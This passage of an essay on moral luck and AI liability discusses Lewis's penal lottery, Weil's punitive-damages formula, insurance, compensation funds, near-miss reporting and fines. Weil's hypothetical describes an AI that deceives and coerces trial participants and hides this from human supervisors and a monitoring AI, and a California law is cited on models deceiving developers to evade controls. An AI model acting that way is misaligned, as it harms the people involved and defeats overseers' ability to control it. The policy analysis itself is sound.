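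Lewis finds the usual reasons for this difference inadequate. The two men are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and the law can't deter hits separately from misses, because nobody who shoots chooses separately whether to hit. A hit is some evidence that the gunman tried harder, but Lewis thinks it is too unreliable to justify a heavier punishment. Even if older criminals tended to try harder than young ones, it would be unjust to increase sentences with age.

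He then suggests a better defence. Imagine that courts punish every attempted murder with a lottery. A man who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one. For a 40% risk, he draws from four short straws and six long ones. Lewis changes this lottery in steps, none of which seems to him to make it less just:

1. An official draws the straws before the trial, at first in secret and then openly.
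2. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously.
3. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
4. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses if the real victim died.

The last version is what the law already does, so Lewis concludes that the existing practice is just only if the lottery is. Defenders of the lottery can argue that equally guilty people face the same odds, and that we often accept lotteries as a fair way to allocate a burden that can't be divided. The objection is that some of these people die and others live. Lewis thinks the defenders have the stronger argument, but he doesn't believe their conclusion. He writes of whether the practice is just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

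Charging the unlucky deployer $10 million works like the last version of Lewis's penal lottery. If a deployer doubles its risk, its chance of having to pay automatically doubles. The charge is easier to defend than Dee's execution if the money goes to the victims, because it covers a loss that somebody would otherwise have to bear. That defence doesn't apply to a fine on top of compensation, and it is hard to see why luck should decide who pays such a fine.

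The deployers' lottery is also less equal than Lewis's. A deployer with $2 million and one with $50 million face the same odds, but the first can lose only a fifth as much. A deployer may also have little idea of the odds it has accepted, whereas Lewis's gunmen know they are endangering someone.

### Taking the losses with the gains

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré defends making people pay according to how their actions turn out, but not as punishment. In *Responsibility and Fault* (1999), he argues that intervening in the world is enough to make a person responsible for what follows. On his view, acting is like placing a bet, and responsibility can depend on luck. People take the credit and profit when their actions turn out well, even by luck, so it would be unfair to leave the losses to others. Honoré thinks this is also fair to those who pay, because people with a normal ability to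 make choices gain more from the arrangement over time than they lose. He treats whether such responsibility brings blame or legal liability as a secondary question, so one can accept much of his view and still agree with Zimmerman that equally careless people deserve equal blame.

The comparison with betting fits a large developer well. Suppose it earns a profit of 10 cents on each of 100 million sessions a year, and one session in a million causes someone a $30,000 loss. Each year it earns $10 million and can expect to pay about $3 million for 100 losses. If the losses are independent, it will almost certainly make a profit every year.

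A sole trader who uses the same agent for 1,000 sessions a year, saving $1 each time, also gains on average, because the expected cost of harm is only $30 a year against savings of $1,000. Most traders will never face a $30,000 claim from a client, but a single one would wipe out 30 years of savings. The unlucky trader will take little comfort from having accepted a favourable bet. Keating (2006) observes in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* that liability for accidents depends heavily on things outside the injurer's control. The developer's scale cancels most of that luck, while the trader needs insurance to do the same.

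A developer can also be in the trader's position if all the harm depends on one unlucky training run. The developer would still be responsible for the losses under Honoré's argument, but its profits from other years might not cover them.

### Damages for catastrophes that didn't happen

Even the largest companies would be unable to pay the damages for a large enough harm. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. A larger disaster might bankrupt the developer, and an extreme one might leave no courts to hear a lawsuit.

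Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, when an AI system does a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would owe punitive damages on top of compensating the victims. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

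Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one victim's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how much the catastrophic risk falls, proportionally, when precautions reduce this kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries. If E_P is the same for every injury in the drug trial, each participant gets $2 billion × (100,000 ÷ 10 million) × 1, or $20 million.

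The last fraction discourages developers from preventing only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. In the comments on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a reader worries that the threat of liability would encourage developers to do this. Weil agrees that the problem is real and says it is why the formula should give heavy weight to the connection between the two risks.

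N is the hardest number to estimate. For each way a catastrophe could happen, Weil suggests using tests to estimate how likely the system is to be capable of causing it, and how likely it would be to do so if it were capable. A 10% chance that it is capable and a 2% chance that it would then act give the 0.2% in the drug trial. Adding up the expected harm from each possibility gives a minimum for the total, because the tests may have missed some possibilities. Jurors would have to base their estimate on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system.

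These punitive damages would stop a developer's penalty from depending on whether a serious risk ends in catastrophe, but only if its system has a smaller accident first. An equally reckless developer whose system never has such an accident would pay nothing. Payments to victims would also depend on luck, since someone with the same injury from an ordinary drug trial would receive $100,000 instead of $20.1 million. A legislature could reduce this difference by sending most of the punitive damages to a public fund.

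The drug-trial calculation treats the smaller accident as certain. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, a $2 billion award would make the developer's expected payment $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The formula can correct for this. C_T is an expected amount, so it would fall to $1 million, which would raise the total award to $20 billion. But that is twice what Weil thinks insurance can cover, so the developer might again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warning accidents.

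Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these risks consistently, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He also points out that such punitive awards might be unconstitutional in the United States. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation (200 times in his example). He thinks legislation is the most likely solution.

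Weil defends relying on jurors' estimates of the risk by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such estimates, and that jurors would at least have seen how the system failed. He thinks the estimates need only be roughly right, provided they aren't systematically too high or too low. But the experiments on hindsight bias suggest that jurors would tend to overestimate the risk. In the drug trial, jurors who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2% would raise the award from $2 billion to $20 billion.

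### Insurance and compensation funds

Other methods don't need a lawsuit over a near-catastrophe, but each requires someone to measure something about the risk.

| Method | Luck it removes | What a regulator, insurer or fund must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Whether a company's own agent happens to cause a large loss | Each company's risk, and how many could have losses at once |
| Compensation fund | Whether the company that harmed someone can afford to pay | How much each company adds to the total risk |
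| Near-miss reporting | Whether someone has to be hurt before others learn of a danger | Failures that did no harm, and how often agents were used |
| Fines for unsafe practice | Whether an unsafe practice happens to cause harm | Whether companies follow the rules, and whether the rules reduce risk |

Insurance can turn a charge for harm into a charge for risk. An insurer that covered all 1,000 deployers would need about $10,000 a year from each, plus its own costs. But a deployer with $2 million has little reason to pay $10,000 for insurance when it expects to pay only $2,000 without it. Weil would therefore require developers of potentially dangerous models to carry insurance, with more cover required for more capable models. A developer could not deploy its model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself.

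The premium encourages care only if the insurer can distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that records of past losses will not be enough, because agents change too quickly. They want insurers to test each agent repeatedly and to ask whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, how much people supervise it, and whether the company records near misses. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and maintains a standard for testing agents, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but insurers would probably struggle to set sensible prices without such information.

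Many companies may already be insured against harm by AI agents without knowing it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that didn't mention AI, so their prices didn't reflect the risk. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A few insurers sell separate AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million.

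Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy that American businesses can buy from 1 January 2027. It covers incidents where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without required approval or produces unsafe output. It may pay for the business's own losses, other people's claims and, where the law allows, some fines and punitive damages. Covering fines protects careful businesses from bad luck, but it also lets careless ones escape the penalty unless the insurer then raises their premiums.

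Insurance works less well if the deployers all use the same model. A shared flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing would cost all 1,000 deployers $10 million each, or $10 billion in total, while the insurer collects $10 million a year. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. They recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would protect the insurers but leave each deployer exposed to its supplier's bad luck in training, which the deployer can do very little about.

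A compensation fund could cover some of those losses. Trout's 2024 proposal would require developers to pay a government programme a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. Since developers would want to understate the risk, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. It would also pay respondents for answers that turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted. In theory, these payments reward honesty if most other respondents are honest. Trout contrasts the proposal with an American nuclear programme that based fees on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

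Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, under which leading AI companies would jointly cover damages that one of them couldn't pay. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, with risk estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. These are easy to measure but reflect a company's size more than its care, so a large, careful developer might pay more for a rival's accident than a small, reckless one would. The fund would protect victims from some bad luck, but what companies paid would depend partly on whether a competitor happened to cause harm. Neither proposal seems to have become law, and in July 2026 Trout and colleagues still listed industry pools and government support among the ideas to explore.

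### Near-miss reports and fines

When an agent deletes the wrong folder but the folder is empty, the owner has had a near miss. Suppose an agent causes one harm and 100 near misses in every million sessions. Over 10 million sessions, a regulator that counts only harms will see about 10, and chance could easily make the number 7 or 13. If it also counts near misses, it will see about 1,000 events, usually within 3% or so of the expected number. It can therefore detect much sooner that an agent is getting worse, provided the near misses have the same causes as the harms.

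NASA has long run a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. Trout and colleagues would like a similar one for AI, but they doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. They also note that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. Weil's punitive damages might make developers even less willing to report, because a report showing how close an accident came to catastrophe could cost them billions. A reporting law could reduce the problem by barring courts from using promptly filed reports as evidence, although this might make it harder for victims to prove their claims.

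The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues point out that much of the information will be available only to regulators. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models also requires developers to report certain incidents. Most of these involve actual harm, but one is a kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither law would require anyone to report an agent that deleted an empty folder.

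Regulators can also fine unsafe practice before an accident happens. Suppose a regulator inspects 100 of the 1,000 deployers each year and fines each one $100,000 if it lacks the $5,000 precaution. If none of them has it, the fines raise $10 million, the same as the other two rules, and even the deployer with $2 million can afford to pay. Its expected fine is $10,000 a year, so it now has a good reason to buy the precaution. Chance still matters, because equally unsafe deployers escape the fine if they aren't inspected, but those fined pay a hundredth of what they would have paid for causing the loss.

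However, the regulator must know which precautions work. Weil objects that AI companies understand their systems better than regulators do, and that fixed rules give them no reason to look for better precautions. This is a good argument for relying on liability when a company can pay for the harm it does, especially if it runs enough sessions that the number of harms closely follows the risk. The argument is much weaker for small deployers and for catastrophes, because liability gives a company too little reason to prevent losses it could not pay for.

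Some recent laws and bills penalise unsafe practice. Under California's law, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety plan, whether or not anyone was hurt. *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois adopted a law in July modelled on those in California and New York. New Jersey is considering both penalties for unsafe practice and liability for harm. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that one bill would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation, while another would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Both bills were still in committee in November.

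These penalties depend on conduct, but their size isn't closely tied to the risk. In Weil's drug-trial example, a $1 million fine would be 0.05% of the $2 billion of expected harm the developer created. Enforcement may also depend on luck, as it seems to have done in California's suit against OpenAI.
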